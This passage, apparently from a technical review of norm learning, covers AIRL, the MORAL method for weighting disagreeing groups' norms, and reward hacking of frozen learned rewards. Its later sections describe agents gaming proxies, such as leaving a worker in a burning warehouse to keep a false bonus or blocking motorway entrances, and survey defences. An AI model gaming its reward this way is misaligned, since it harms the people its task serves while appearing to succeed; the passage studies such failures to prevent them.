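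Two further runs tested the written and the learned norms separately. With only the written rules, the agent accelerated so hard that it crossed by step 150 without having to wait, which was legal but unlike how any of the drivers behaved. With only the learned norms, it set off like the other drivers, slowed down at the junction and then drove through without giving way, finishing around step 160. It did this even at α = 0.1, when a complete violation reduces its reward for 45 steps. The moving weight therefore failed to deter the most rewarding violation, which the override prevented in the full method.

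Another weakness of the learned part, which Varys and colleagues concede, is that it cannot distinguish considerate behaviour from antisocial behaviour that is legal and present in the data. In the one-choice example, if the model counted every recorded action as acceptable, the agent would lose no reputation for taking the shortcut that demonstrators take 1% of the time. A weighted sum partly avoids this problem, because AIRL would score the shortcut 4.5 points below helping. Varys and colleagues suggest taking the frequency of behaviour into account, as Wu and Lin did, but a designer would then have to decide how rare an action must be before it counts as a violation.

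## Combining the norms of people who disagree

When groups of demonstrators follow different norms, the designer has to weight each group's norm model and the task, and no choice of weights will suit every group. MORAL finds the weights by showing a person pairs of the agent's runs and asking which run in each pair is better.

Peschl and colleagues first sort the demonstrations by group and run AIRL once for each group, which produces norm models f₁ to f_k. They freeze these models, divide each by its imitation policy's return, and train a new agent on

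w₀r₀ + w₁f₁ + … + w_kf_k

where r₀ is the task reward. Since nobody knows the right weights in advance, the program keeps a probability distribution over them. Before the first answer, all combinations of non-negative weights whose squares add up to at most 1 are equally likely. The program trains the policy for a while on the average of these weights, then shows an adviser two of the policy's recent runs. The adviser's answer makes some weights more probable and others less, and the same policy continues training on the new average. At the end the designer has one policy and an estimate of the weights behind it, whereas Peschl's earlier sweep over λ needed a separate policy for every value.

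The adviser only judges what happened in the two runs and never has to interpret a norm model's scores. To learn from the answers, the program uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred | w) = exp(w·r(A)) / (exp(w·r(A)) + exp(w·r(B)))

Here r(A) lists the total of each reward over run A, and w·r(A) is the weighted sum of those totals. If two runs have equal sums, each wins half the time. A run whose sum is one point higher wins 73% of the time, so the model allows for mistaken answers. After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of every w by the probability of that answer under that w, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

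### How much one answer changes

Suppose there is one task reward and one norm model. Run A scores 0.25 on the task and 1.0 on the norm, while run B scores 1.0 and 0.67. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider only two possible weightings, which start out equally likely.

| Weights (task, norm) | Weighted score of A | Weighted score of B | P(A preferred) | P(A preferred), all rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
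| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.005 |

If the adviser prefers A, the probability of the first weighting rises from 50% to 0.53/(0.53 + 0.37) = 59%, and the average weights move only slightly, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.55). With rewards ten times larger, the same answer raises the probability to 99% and moves the average to (0.20, 0.80). The program is now almost certain, although the adviser's answer was no more emphatic. If that answer was a mistake, the agent will train on the wrong weights until several later answers bring the probability back down.

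This is the practical reason for normalizing the norm models before asking any questions. When Peschl multiplied the warehouse's task reward by ten in the thesis, the results varied much more from one training run to the next. He suggests that a designer could also multiply all the rewards by a small constant, which would make each answer count for less but require more answers. He did not need to do this in his own experiments.

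### Choosing which runs to show

People's time is expensive, so the program tries to ask questions whose answers will rule out many weights. It gives each pair of runs the score

min( E[1 − P(A preferred | w)], E[1 − P(B preferred | w)] )

where E averages over the current distribution of weights, and it shows the adviser the pair with the highest score. The first quantity is the share of probability that the answer "A" would remove before rescaling, and the second is the share that "B" would remove. Taking the smaller of the two means that the question is worth asking whichever answer comes back.

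The rule has a flaw if one uses it with the Bradley–Terry formula. The two quantities then always add up to 1, so no pair can score above 0.5, and a pair of identical runs scores exactly 0.5 although comparing them would teach the program nothing. The pair in the table scores 0.45 and would lose to it. When sampling weights, Peschl and colleagues replace the formula with a simpler one,

min(1, exp(w·(r(A) − r(B))))

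under which identical runs score 0 and the pair in the table scores 0.05. They introduce this substitute only to make the sampling easier and print the query rule with the original formula. Anyone reimplementing MORAL should use the substitute in both places.

The program cannot search every run the agent might make, so before each policy update it draws one pair from the latest runs, and it keeps the best pair found since the last question. With the warehouse settings, it draws about 270 pairs per question. All of them come from the current policy, so if the agent has stopped trying something, the adviser never sees it and so can't approve of it. Peschl and colleagues recommend a separate exploring policy for worlds where rewards are rare.

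### What a weighted sum of norm models does

For a single norm model, training amounts to penalizing the agent for straying from the demonstrators. Peschl and colleagues extend this reading to several groups. Leave the task reward aside for a moment and let the weights on the norm models be non-negative and add up to 1. The policy that maximizes

E[Σₜ (Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ − log π)]

also minimizes Σᵢ wᵢKLᵢ, where KLᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's runs and the runs that fᵢ predicts for group i.

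The proof takes two lines. As with a single norm, KLᵢ = E[Σₜ (log π − fᵢ)] + log Zᵢ. Multiplying by wᵢ and adding over the groups gives

Σᵢ wᵢKLᵢ = E[Σₜ (log π − Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ)] + Σᵢ wᵢ log Zᵢ

because the weights on log π add up to 1. The last term does not depend on the policy, and the rest is the objective with its sign reversed, so minimizing one side maximizes the other. With a task reward, the agent maximizes its task return minus a penalty for each group, and the adviser's answers determine how large each penalty is.

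Peschl adds in the thesis that the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of divergences is proportional to a geometric mean of the groups' distributions,

p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × p_k^w_k

If a careful group steps on a vase in its way 0.1% of the time and a careless group of equal weight does so 50% of the time, the geometric mean gives stepping on the vase √(0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.022 and walking around it √(0.999 × 0.5) ≈ 0.707. After normalization, the combined policy steps on the vase about 3% of the time, whereas an agent that imitated the pooled recordings would do so 25% of the time. But the geometric mean also discourages anything that one group merely never happened to do, such as visiting a storeroom, even if the other group does it often.

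These results describe the method's general tendency more accurately than the trained agents' behaviour. The geometric mean is exact only for a single choice, or for runs from a fixed starting position in a world without chance events, because elsewhere the agent can't produce every distribution over runs. The experiments also depart from the theorem's conditions, since the weights don't have to add up to 1 and the bonus for varied behaviour has a weight of only 0.25.

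### One norm and a task

Peschl and colleagues first tested MORAL in the burning warehouse, which they call Emergency. There is only one norm here, so the questions are used to set the balance between rescuing workers and using the extinguisher. The adviser is a short program that picks the run that saves more people or, if both save the same number, the run with more time at the extinguisher.

As a baseline, they trained an agent with a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues published in 2017. It learns a single reward network from comparisons of runs, without demonstrations or a task reward. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

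| | MORAL | Comparisons only |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Steps at the extinguisher, out of 75 | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Comparisons | 25 | 1,000 |
| Training steps in the results table | 3 million, plus 3 million for the norm model | 12 million |

The paper's text and list of settings give 6 million training steps for the stage with questions, but its results table gives 3 million. Depending on which is right, the rival method had either twice as much training as MORAL or a third more.

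MORAL's agent first learned to save people and then spent more and more time on the extinguisher. The other agent started with the extinguisher, and after 2 million steps it was still saving no more than two people.

MORAL started with more information than its rival. It had the task reward, so it didn't have to learn that the extinguisher tile was valuable, and it had 50 demonstrations of rescues. The rival had to learn about both from the adviser's choices. The adviser considers the extinguisher only to break ties, so a comparison carries information about it only when both runs save the same number of people. In his thesis, Peschl urges caution in comparing the two methods, but he doubts that missing information fully explains the rival's poor final result. He suspects that its single network lost what it had learned about the extinguisher as it learned about rescues. A fairer test would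 have given the rival the task reward too, but Peschl and colleagues considered this difficult because the learned reward keeps changing during training while the task reward stays fixed. The experiment shows how much a known task reward and a few demonstrations help, but it gives less evidence about which method makes better use of comparisons.

Training with fewer questions also produced usable agents. With ten questions, the agent still saved everybody but spent less time at the extinguisher, and with five it did little besides rescue people. Peschl then had the adviser answer at random in up to 30% of cases, so up to about 15% of answers were wrong. Average performance hardly changed, though results differed more between seeds. The warehouse is an easy test of this because there is only one ratio of weights to find.

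### Two groups that disagree

The Delivery environment introduces a conflict between norms. The robot has 50 steps to deliver packages to 12 places, help 12 people and clean 12 dirty tiles, which is not enough time to finish even one of the three jobs. It also breaks any of the eight vases that it steps on. The task reward gives one point per delivery and nothing for anything else. One demonstrator helps people and the other cleans tiles, but both avoid the vases. Peschl trained the demonstrators with a point for each act of help or cleaning and a penalty of one point for each broken vase.

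The adviser has a target ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning. It converts the three counts from each run into shares and prefers the run whose shares have the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target shares. It ignores vases and how much the robot gets done, so if the target is equal shares, a robot that did one of each job would satisfy it as well as one that did five of each. No weighted sum of rewards reproduces this preference exactly, so the test is somewhat harder than one in which the adviser follows MORAL's assumptions.

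Peschl first left out the task reward and had the adviser ask for ratios between the two norms ranging from about 1:6 to 6:1. The agents came close to the requested ratios and broke almost no vases at any of them. He also trained agents on hand-written rewards for helping and cleaning. These agents helped and cleaned slightly more but broke many more vases, because nobody had written a penalty for breaking them. The norm models supplied that penalty without anyone having to think of it. This is the clearest success in the work on MORAL, and it fits the geometric mean, under which the combined policy avoids anything that every group avoids, whatever the weights.

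With the task reward included, Peschl and colleagues trained an agent for every combination of 1, 2 and 3 as the desired numbers of deliveries, people helped and tiles cleaned. These 27 combinations give 25 different ratios, and the adviser answered 25 questions for each agent. Most agents matched their ratio closely. For example, one agent trained for 1:2:3 averaged about three deliveries, five people helped and seven tiles cleaned. Its divergence from the requested ratio was 0.004, whereas the divergence would have been 0.096 for an agent that ignored the adviser and did equal amounts of each job.

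The agents broke more vases as the weight on deliveries rose. Both norm models include avoiding vases, but the task reward does not, so giving the task more weight weakens every norm, including this one that both groups share. The adviser's answers could not correct this because the adviser never looked at the vases. A designer who lets people adjust the balance between task and norms should therefore check whether agents still follow the shared norms when the task weight is high, or set a separate limit on violations that everyone rejects.

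The method that learns from comparisons alone did worse in Delivery too, even with 5,000 comparisons. It only loosely matched the requested ratios, and it failed to learn to avoid vases when those ratios favoured helping or cleaning. Peschl and colleagues suspect this was because runs with few broken vases seldom came up in the comparisons. The set-up also favoured MORAL, because the adviser for the comparison-only method preferred whichever run came closer to a trained MORAL agent's average results, including those for vases. The method was therefore trained to match MORAL's results rather than exceed them.

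With more than ten questions, choosing pairs by the query rule gave less than half the average divergence of choosing them at random, but with very few questions it did worse. Peschl's explanation is that the answer to each well-chosen question removes a large piece from one side of the distribution, so the average weights move away from the right values until later answers trim the other sides. A designer who can ask only five questions might do as well to pick them at random.

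Wrong answers did more damage here than in the warehouse. With 50 questions, the divergence rose sharply when the adviser answered at random 10% of the time, then grew more slowly as that share increased. Even at 30%, the result was slightly better than with randomly chosen pairs and perfect answers. Real advisers would probably err differently. Someone who overlooks vases would make the same mistake every time, and asking more questions would not average it out.

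### Who decides between the groups

MORAL learns each group's behavior from that group's demonstrations, but whoever answers its questions determines how much weight each group gets. In all the experiments, a single simulated adviser with a clear preference answers them. Peschl acknowledges that a person or a voting procedure must always decide the final balance. The method therefore leaves a disagreement between groups to one person, who may belong to one of them.

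Letting both groups answer may still be unfair. MORAL assumes that all the answers come from a single set of weights, so it treats a disagreement between two people as one person's inconsistency. Suppose that one group in the example above prefers run A, the other prefers run B, and each answers once. At the original scale, the two answers nearly cancel, and the norm-heavy weighting ends with a probability of 52%. If the rewards are ten times larger, it ends with 97%, because a preference for A is almost impossible under the task-heavy weighting, while either answer is plausible under the norm-heavy one. The group that prefers A therefore wins because of the reward scale, even though both groups answered equally often. A group could also gain influence by answering more questions.

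Peschl links MORAL to a theorem in social choice theory by the economist John Harsanyi. In Peschl's version, each expert has a utility function, and the Pareto boundary, which plots the returns of all Pareto-optimal policies, is convex. A policy is then Pareto-optimal for the experts exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Peschl states no condition on the weights, but they have to be positive. If they could all be zero, every policy would maximize the sum and so count as Pareto-optimal. A designer who wants a Pareto-optimal policy can therefore search among weighted sums only.

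Both of the theorem's main assumptions can fail. The first is that the boundary is convex, which is not true in the warehouse example, where no weighting selects one of the policies. Choosing between policies by coin toss before each run makes the boundary convex, but then one group may get its way on a given day while the other gets nothing. The second assumption is that the experts agree about how the world works. If one group believes that a chemical is harmless and the other that it is poisonous, a Pareto-optimal agent would have to shift weight over time towards the group whose predictions come true, instead of keeping the weights fixed. Peschl assumes that all experts have the same beliefs.

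Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine which weights are fair. An agent that gives one group 99.9% of the weight is just as Pareto-optimal as one that divides the weight equally. Norm models also aren't utilities in Harsanyi's sense, since what a group does most regularly need not be what it cares about most. The policy MORAL finds is at best Pareto-optimal for the learned norm models. Whether it is also a good compromise for the people in those groups depends on how well the models capture what matters to them.

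### Giving each group its own policy

Later work has moved away from a single compromise. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a set of policies in advance and switching between them as a user's preferences change. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues argue that one set of weights for a whole society misrepresents its diversity. They look for a small number of groups, each with its own weights, without needing anyone to label the groups beforehand.

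Their model starts from a list of named values, such as safety or comfort, and assumes that people largely agree on what serves each value and disagree mainly about how much each value matters. Three measures describe how well a division of people into groups works. Coherence is the share of people's judgements about single values that the learned model reproduces. Representativeness is the share of each person's overall preferences that their group's weights reproduce, averaged over everybody. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups differ. One group for everybody gives the shortest description, while a group for each person gives the most accurate one, so the method has to trade accuracy against the number of groups. They applied the method to real data on people's choices between train routes, where each decision stands alone.

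*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that act over many steps. Each person compares pairs of runs and says which run serves each value better and which they prefer overall. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's answers, then adjusts the groups' weights and the reward for each value, and repeats these two steps. Meanwhile, it trains a policy network that takes the weights as an input, so one network can act for any group. It also keeps asking people about new runs from this network.

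They tested the method on simulated people in two small worlds. In the first, 15 firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs, using five different weightings. In the second, 28 people with 14 weightings judge a car by whether it reaches its destination, avoids hitting pedestrians and avoids bumps. They compared the method with an earlier one that also learns several rewards from comparisons but does not look for groups, so they gave the earlier method evenly spaced weightings and assigned each person to the one that fitted best. In the table, "worst loss" is how much less reward the learned policies earn than reference policies, under the weighting where that gap is largest. All figures are averages over ten random seeds.

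| World and method | Representativeness | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: new method | 0.968 | 0.17 |
| Firefighters: earlier method | 0.922 | 1.24 |
| Car: new method | 0.908 | 1.52 |
| Car: earlier method | 0.890 | 1.78 |

The new method found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, while the earlier method usually found only two. In the car world, the new method found four to six groups for 14 weightings and still predicted people's preferences slightly better than the earlier method, which used more groups. The difference in worst loss there is small compared with the variation between seeds.

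A third method in the experiment learned only from a fixed set of comparisons. It reproduced 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences, almost as many as the earlier method, but agents trained on its rewards were useless, so a high score of this kind doesn't guarantee that a reward is fit for training. The comparisons had not covered the situations that the agents reached once they began to pursue the learned reward. Asking for preferences between the agent's own runs during training, as MORAL also does, corrected this.

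With the new method, only 47% of the firefighter groups' policies lay exactly on the best possible trade-off, although most of the rest came close. Two groups sometimes ended up with the same policy. The method also needs many judgements. The 15 firefighters supplied 4,500 before the questions during training began. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list reducing the number of questions during training as one of the conditions for real use.

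They also object to learning values from demonstrations, and their objection applies to MORAL. A reward learned only from good behaviour may recognize the best runs and still rank the others badly, and an agent that must compromise between groups will often have to choose among runs that no group would have demonstrated. Comparisons of mediocre runs provide evidence about these cases. But somebody has to name the values before anyone can answer questions about them, and for a norm that nobody has put into words, a demonstration may be the only evidence available. A combined method would learn the unnamed norms from demonstrations and use comparisons to find the groups, which might remove MORAL's need for labelled recordings.

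Separate policies suit products that each serve one person, such as a car whose owner cares more about comfort than speed, but they don't settle disagreements over something people share. In Delivery, the group that wants help and the group that wants clean streets share one robot, so a separate policy for each group would leave them arguing about which policy to run.

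## When the agent satisfies the norm model but breaks the norm

A norm model is most accurate in the situations that the demonstrators and the policy trained against it visited often. If the designer then freezes the model and trains a new agent on its scores combined with a task reward, the task reward draws the agent into other situations. The model's scores there depend on how the network extrapolates, and some will be too high. Because training shifts the agent towards whatever earns more reward, the agent tends to find behaviour that scores well on the norm model but breaks the norm.

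A hypothetical warehouse case shows how small an error can cause this. Suppose f gives 1 point per rescue, wrongly gives 0.1 points for each step on the extinguisher tile while somebody is still lost, and gives nothing for anything else. The discriminator had few examples from which to correct this error, because the demonstrators rarely stood on the tile before rescuing everyone and, by the end of training, the policy that imitated them rarely did either. A new agent trains with a norm weight of 0.8 and the usual task reward of 0.1 per step on the tile. It has 75 steps, and each rescue takes four. We ignore the walk to the tile.

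| | Saves six, then uses the extinguisher | Saves five, then uses the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on the tile | 51 | 55 |
| Norm model's total | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Task reward | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Weighted sum | 5.8 | 9.5 |

The best policy leaves one worker in the burning building, because the last rescue would end the false bonus. The norm model even gives this policy a higher total than a perfect rescuer. Any error above about 0.016 points per step, less than 2% of the value of a rescue, is enough for the agent to score higher by leaving somebody behind. This policy would not have lasted while AIRL was still running, because the discriminator would have lowered the score of its steps on the tile.

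### Rewards that train one agent and fail the next

The best f is log πE(a|s) plus log(dE(s)/dπ(s)), which compares how often the demonstrators visit each state with how often the policy trained alongside f does. Suppose training ends while the policy still visits one corner of the warehouse a tenth as often as the demonstrators. Every move in that corner then scores log 10 ≈ 2.3 points more than it would from log πE(a|s) alone. During training, this bonus draws the policy back to the corner and shrinks as the policy returns. In a frozen norm model the bonus never shrinks, so a new agent can collect it at every step by staying in the corner.

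Peschl and colleagues call their learned rewards "entangled" with the states that the original policy visited. They found that new policies trained on these rewards performed worse, but they don't report by how much. The loss was evidently tolerable in the warehouse, since MORAL's agents also train on a frozen norm model and saved nearly all the workers.

They compare their finding with a worse one from Gleave and Habryka (2018). *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that training a new policy on an AIRL reward failed from most random starting points, even when AIRL's own policy performed well. A single successful retraining may therefore be luck. In the paper's test, a car in a valley earns 100 points for reaching the flag on one mountain and loses 100 for touching the flag on the other. When the right flag was always on the same side, AIRL produced near-optimal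 results. When the side changed at random between runs, AIRL's own policy was unreliable even after 100 demonstrations, so the trouble there began before any retraining. Gleave and Habryka plot only the best of five random seeds and don't count the failures, so it is hard to tell how common they were.

### Common sense for a robot arm

The most direct evidence comes from Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. They split the reward much as Peschl does, into a known task reward that defines the job and an unknown "common-sense" reward for how to behave while doing it. Their discriminator for task t is

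D = exp(f + r_t) / (exp(f + r_t) + π_t)

where r_t is the task reward and π_t the policy for that task. Because r_t is already in the formula, f doesn't have to explain why the experts pursue the task and can concentrate on how they do it.

The experiments use Meta-world, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. Glazer and colleagues invented two norms. One penalizes the arm in proportion to how far its gripper's speed is from 0.8, and the other in proportion to how far the total size of its motor commands is from 3. Neither norm depends on the task, so a norm model that had learned one should work for any task.

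They first trained with 60,000 expert runs on a single task, in which the arm reaches for a point behind a wall. The policy trained alongside f learned the norm. A new agent trained on the finished f and the task reward did not learn it, although the task and target were the same. The learned scores correlated only 0.18 with the true ones. Two other tasks gave similar results. Every agent completed its task 100% of the time, so a designer who checked only task success would have missed the failure to learn the norm.

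They then varied the demonstrations. The table gives the agents' speed and command size as a share of the target, so 1 means an exact match. The last two rows are converted from reported averages.

| Norm model trained on | New agent's task | Speed | Command size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five targets in one task | Same task, new targets | 0.82–0.93 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Five targets in one task | A different task | 0.20–0.50 | 0.43–0.63 |
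| Six tasks, five targets each | An unseen task | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| No norm model | The same unseen task | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The five-target models used 50,000 runs in all, fewer than the single-target model that failed, so variety mattered more than quantity. But on a different task, their results were in the same range as those with no norm model. With six tasks, the correlation between learned and true scores on an unseen task rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for command size, and the agents still succeeded about 99% of the time or more. A comparison method that learned each task's reward as a whole succeeded only 63.5% to 67.5% of the time.

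The remedy works for the same reason that training on several tasks narrows a learned prohibition. A score that depends on one policy's route or one task's surroundings does not help identify experts elsewhere, so training on other tasks removes that dependence. The warehouse may have had some of this protection, because every run starts from a new arrangement of workers. Demonstrators who do several jobs in the building and interrupt each one to rescue people would add more.

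Those demonstrators would have to pursue their jobs, as Glazer and colleagues' experts did. If they ignored their jobs, as Peschl's did, f + r_t would have to equal log πE, so the norm model f would contain −r_t and cancel the task reward. An agent trained on the sum of the two would then ignore its job as well. The two norms are also easier to teach than a duty to rescue, because they apply at every step and any recording illustrates them, whereas help for a lost worker appears only in recordings where somebody is lost.

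### When a proxy can mislead

Theorists call a reward that stands in for the real aim a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on it is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

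This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The argument is simplest when the robot can choose at random, before each run, between the best policy and the worst. Suppose some policy π is as good as a 90% chance of the best policy under the true reward, but only as good as a 70% chance under the proxy. An 80% chance of the best policy then scores higher than π on the proxy but lower on the true reward. To rule this out, the two percentages must agree for every policy, which means both rewards rank the policies the same way.

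Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps in principle. Skalse and colleagues claimed that for any such list, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without treating them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. This condition is needed because with only two policies, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or treat them as equal, and none of these qualifies.

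The warehouse nearly meets the conditions of the first theorem. It has finitely many states and actions, and a policy trained with an entropy bonus gives every action some probability, although a network can't represent every such policy. A learned f will almost certainly rank some pair of policies wrongly, so it is almost certainly hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion is weak. A tiny difference between two policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other. Their definition also counts cases where the proxy underrates an excellent policy, which are harmless if training never finds that policy. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deploying it.

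### Low training error and high loss

Accurate scores during training do not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, because the new agent changes which scores matter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes this point about language models, where developers fit a reward to human judgements and then optimize against it. How much the change matters depends on what theorists call coverage. For a policy π, let

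C = E_π[ρπ/ρ_data]

where ρπ and ρ_data are the shares of moves of each kind made by the policy and found in the training data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a coefficient of this form for language models. If ε is the norm model's error on a move, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average |ε| under π ≤ √(C × average ε² in training)

Suppose a norm model is exactly right on 9,999 of every 10,000 training moves and overrates the remaining one by 10 points. Its mean squared error is only 0.01. If a new agent makes that kind of move half the time, C is about 2,500, and both the bound and the actual average error are 5 points per move. A low training error therefore guarantees a low average error only if C is small for every policy the agent might adopt.

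That condition probably fails in the warehouse. In the hypothetical case, the new agent spends 55 of 75 steps on the tile while somebody is still lost. If 0.1% of the training moves were of this kind, C would be at least 540, and the average error could be 23 times the root-mean-square error in training. There is also no direct measurement of ε to put into the formula, because the discriminator's loss measures how well it separates two sources of behaviour, not how far f is from anybody's true norm.

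For language models, Huang and colleagues show that methods based on the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty need data with good coverage of every policy that training might consider. Their alternative needs good coverage only of the policy it aims to match, so poor data elsewhere does less harm. But their proof assumes an agent that makes a single choice, a bounded reward, and human comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so it doesn't cover the warehouse agent, which makes 75 choices in a row and learns from demonstrations.

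### Why performance rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why a bad proxy can look good for much of training. Suppose an agent has one state and three actions: rescuing somebody, loitering on a misjudged tile and doing nothing. Rescue has a true value of 1 point, and the other actions have none. The proxy gives 1 point for rescue and 1.2 for loitering. At first, the agent chooses the three actions with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, respectively.

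Training that always follows the steepest increase in the proxy first shifts probability from doing nothing to both other actions, so the chance of a rescue rises from 0.20 to 0.42. Once the probability of doing nothing reaches zero, the agent can earn more only by replacing rescue with loitering, and the chance of a rescue falls to zero. If the proxy had given loitering 0.8 points, which is also wrong, the chance of a rescue would have risen to 0.60 by that point and then to 1.

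The same thing happens in larger environments. The set of possible visit frequencies is a many-sided solid, and training moves in a straight line until it hits a face and turns. If the proxy is not too far from the true reward, the first stretch always improves both, but the true reward may fall after any later turn. Karwowski and colleagues tested random pairs of rewards in grid worlds and other small environments, with 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell after an initial rise. This figure does not estimate how often learned norm models fail, because the experiments used artificial mixtures of random rewards. Short-sighted agents were less affected, but Peschl's agents are very far-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.999.

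### Defences and what they cost

The most obvious defence is to keep training the norm model while the agent learns. In Peschl's single loop, the discriminator can lower a false bonus as soon as the agent exploits it. However, this requires a new norm model for every λ, and the discriminator may lower the score for legitimate work along with the false bonus. Including the task reward in the discriminator, as Glazer and colleagues do, reduces the risk to legitimate work if the demonstrators were performing the task.

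Another defence keeps the norm model frozen and penalizes the agent for departing from familiar behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy whose behaviour is acceptable, and assume that the proxy and true reward have a correlation of r > 0 over the moves that this policy makes. For a new policy that makes only moves that the base policy sometimes makes, they prove

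true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

where both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the rewards it receives. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of μπ/μ_base − 1 over the new policy's moves, where μ is the share of time that a policy spends on each move. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better than the base policy in truth as well as on the proxy.

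The base policy largely determines how far the proxy must rise before the theorem guarantees any improvement. Suppose r = 0.8 and the new agent spends 73% of its time on the extinguisher tile. If the base policy spends 1% of its time there, χ² is about 53 even if we count only presence on the tile, and the proxy must rise by 4.4 standard deviations. If the base policy spends 20% of its time there, a rise of 0.8 standard deviations is enough. The behavior of demonstrators who ignore the agent's job is therefore a poor base policy for this penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that no method of this kind can guarantee an improvement in general, so the designer may have to settle for the base policy.

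Their penalty grows faster than the Kullback–Leibler penalty in Peschl's single loop as the agent favors moves that the base policy rarely makes. For a move that the agent makes 1,000 times as often as the base policy, the ratio in χ² is 1,000, while the logarithm in the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only 6.9. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler penalty, theirs compares the situations that the policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, which eventually took patients' blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

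The table shows the true reward agents earned with different kinds of training. Each environment had a faulty, hand-written proxy reward. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy rewarded average speed, and the agent learned to block motorway entrances so cars already on the motorway could go faster.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | True reward |
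|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented the collapse everywhere, although in the pandemic simulation it achieved little of the possible improvement. These results use the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they had the true reward. A designer who relies on a proxy doesn't have it. The theorem suggests a strength, but it depends on r, which the designer doesn't know either. To estimate the divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to tell the new agent's moves from the base policy's, so this defence brings back some of the adversarial training that freezing was meant to end. *Robust Optimization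 for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead optimizes for the worst case among the possible true rewards, and reports better worst-case performance and stability than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

A designer could also train several norm models and use the lowest score. If five models make independent errors in an unfamiliar state, each as likely to be too high as too low, all five overrate that state only one time in 32. But if the errors are normally distributed, the lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low, which also discourages harmless unfamiliar behaviour. Five models would need about 15 million training steps in the warehouse instead of 3 million, and the designer would have to put their scores on a common scale before comparing them. The errors probably wouldn't be independent either, because all five models would learn from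 the same demonstrations and have the same gaps.

Stopping early avoids the later, harmful part of training. Karwowski and colleagues give a stopping rule that requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, viewed as vectors. Training stops once the proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. In the three-action example, with the correct θ, this happens as soon as the probability of doing nothing reaches zero. With the proxy of 1.2 for loitering, the rule preserves a rescue probability of 0.42, which would otherwise have fallen to zero. With the proxy of 0.8, it stops training at a rescue probability of 0.60, which would otherwise have risen to 1. In their experiments, the rule always prevented a fall in the true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.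 If the designer underestimates θ, the rule may give no protection.

New demonstrations can supply the missing data that caused the problem. The designer can take situations that the new agent reached, such as standing on the tile with one worker lost, and record what people do from there. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies a related approach, which repairs a faulty proxy with human feedback. Under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy, so the reward is no longer hackable in the sense used by Laidlaw and colleagues. Recording demonstrations takes people's time, and every retrained agent may find a new gap that needs more of them. For a robot whose mistakes are harmless in simulation, new demonstrations still seem the best use of a limited budget, with a penalty on unfamiliar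 behaviour to limit the damage from any remaining gaps.

### Gaming the reward models of language models

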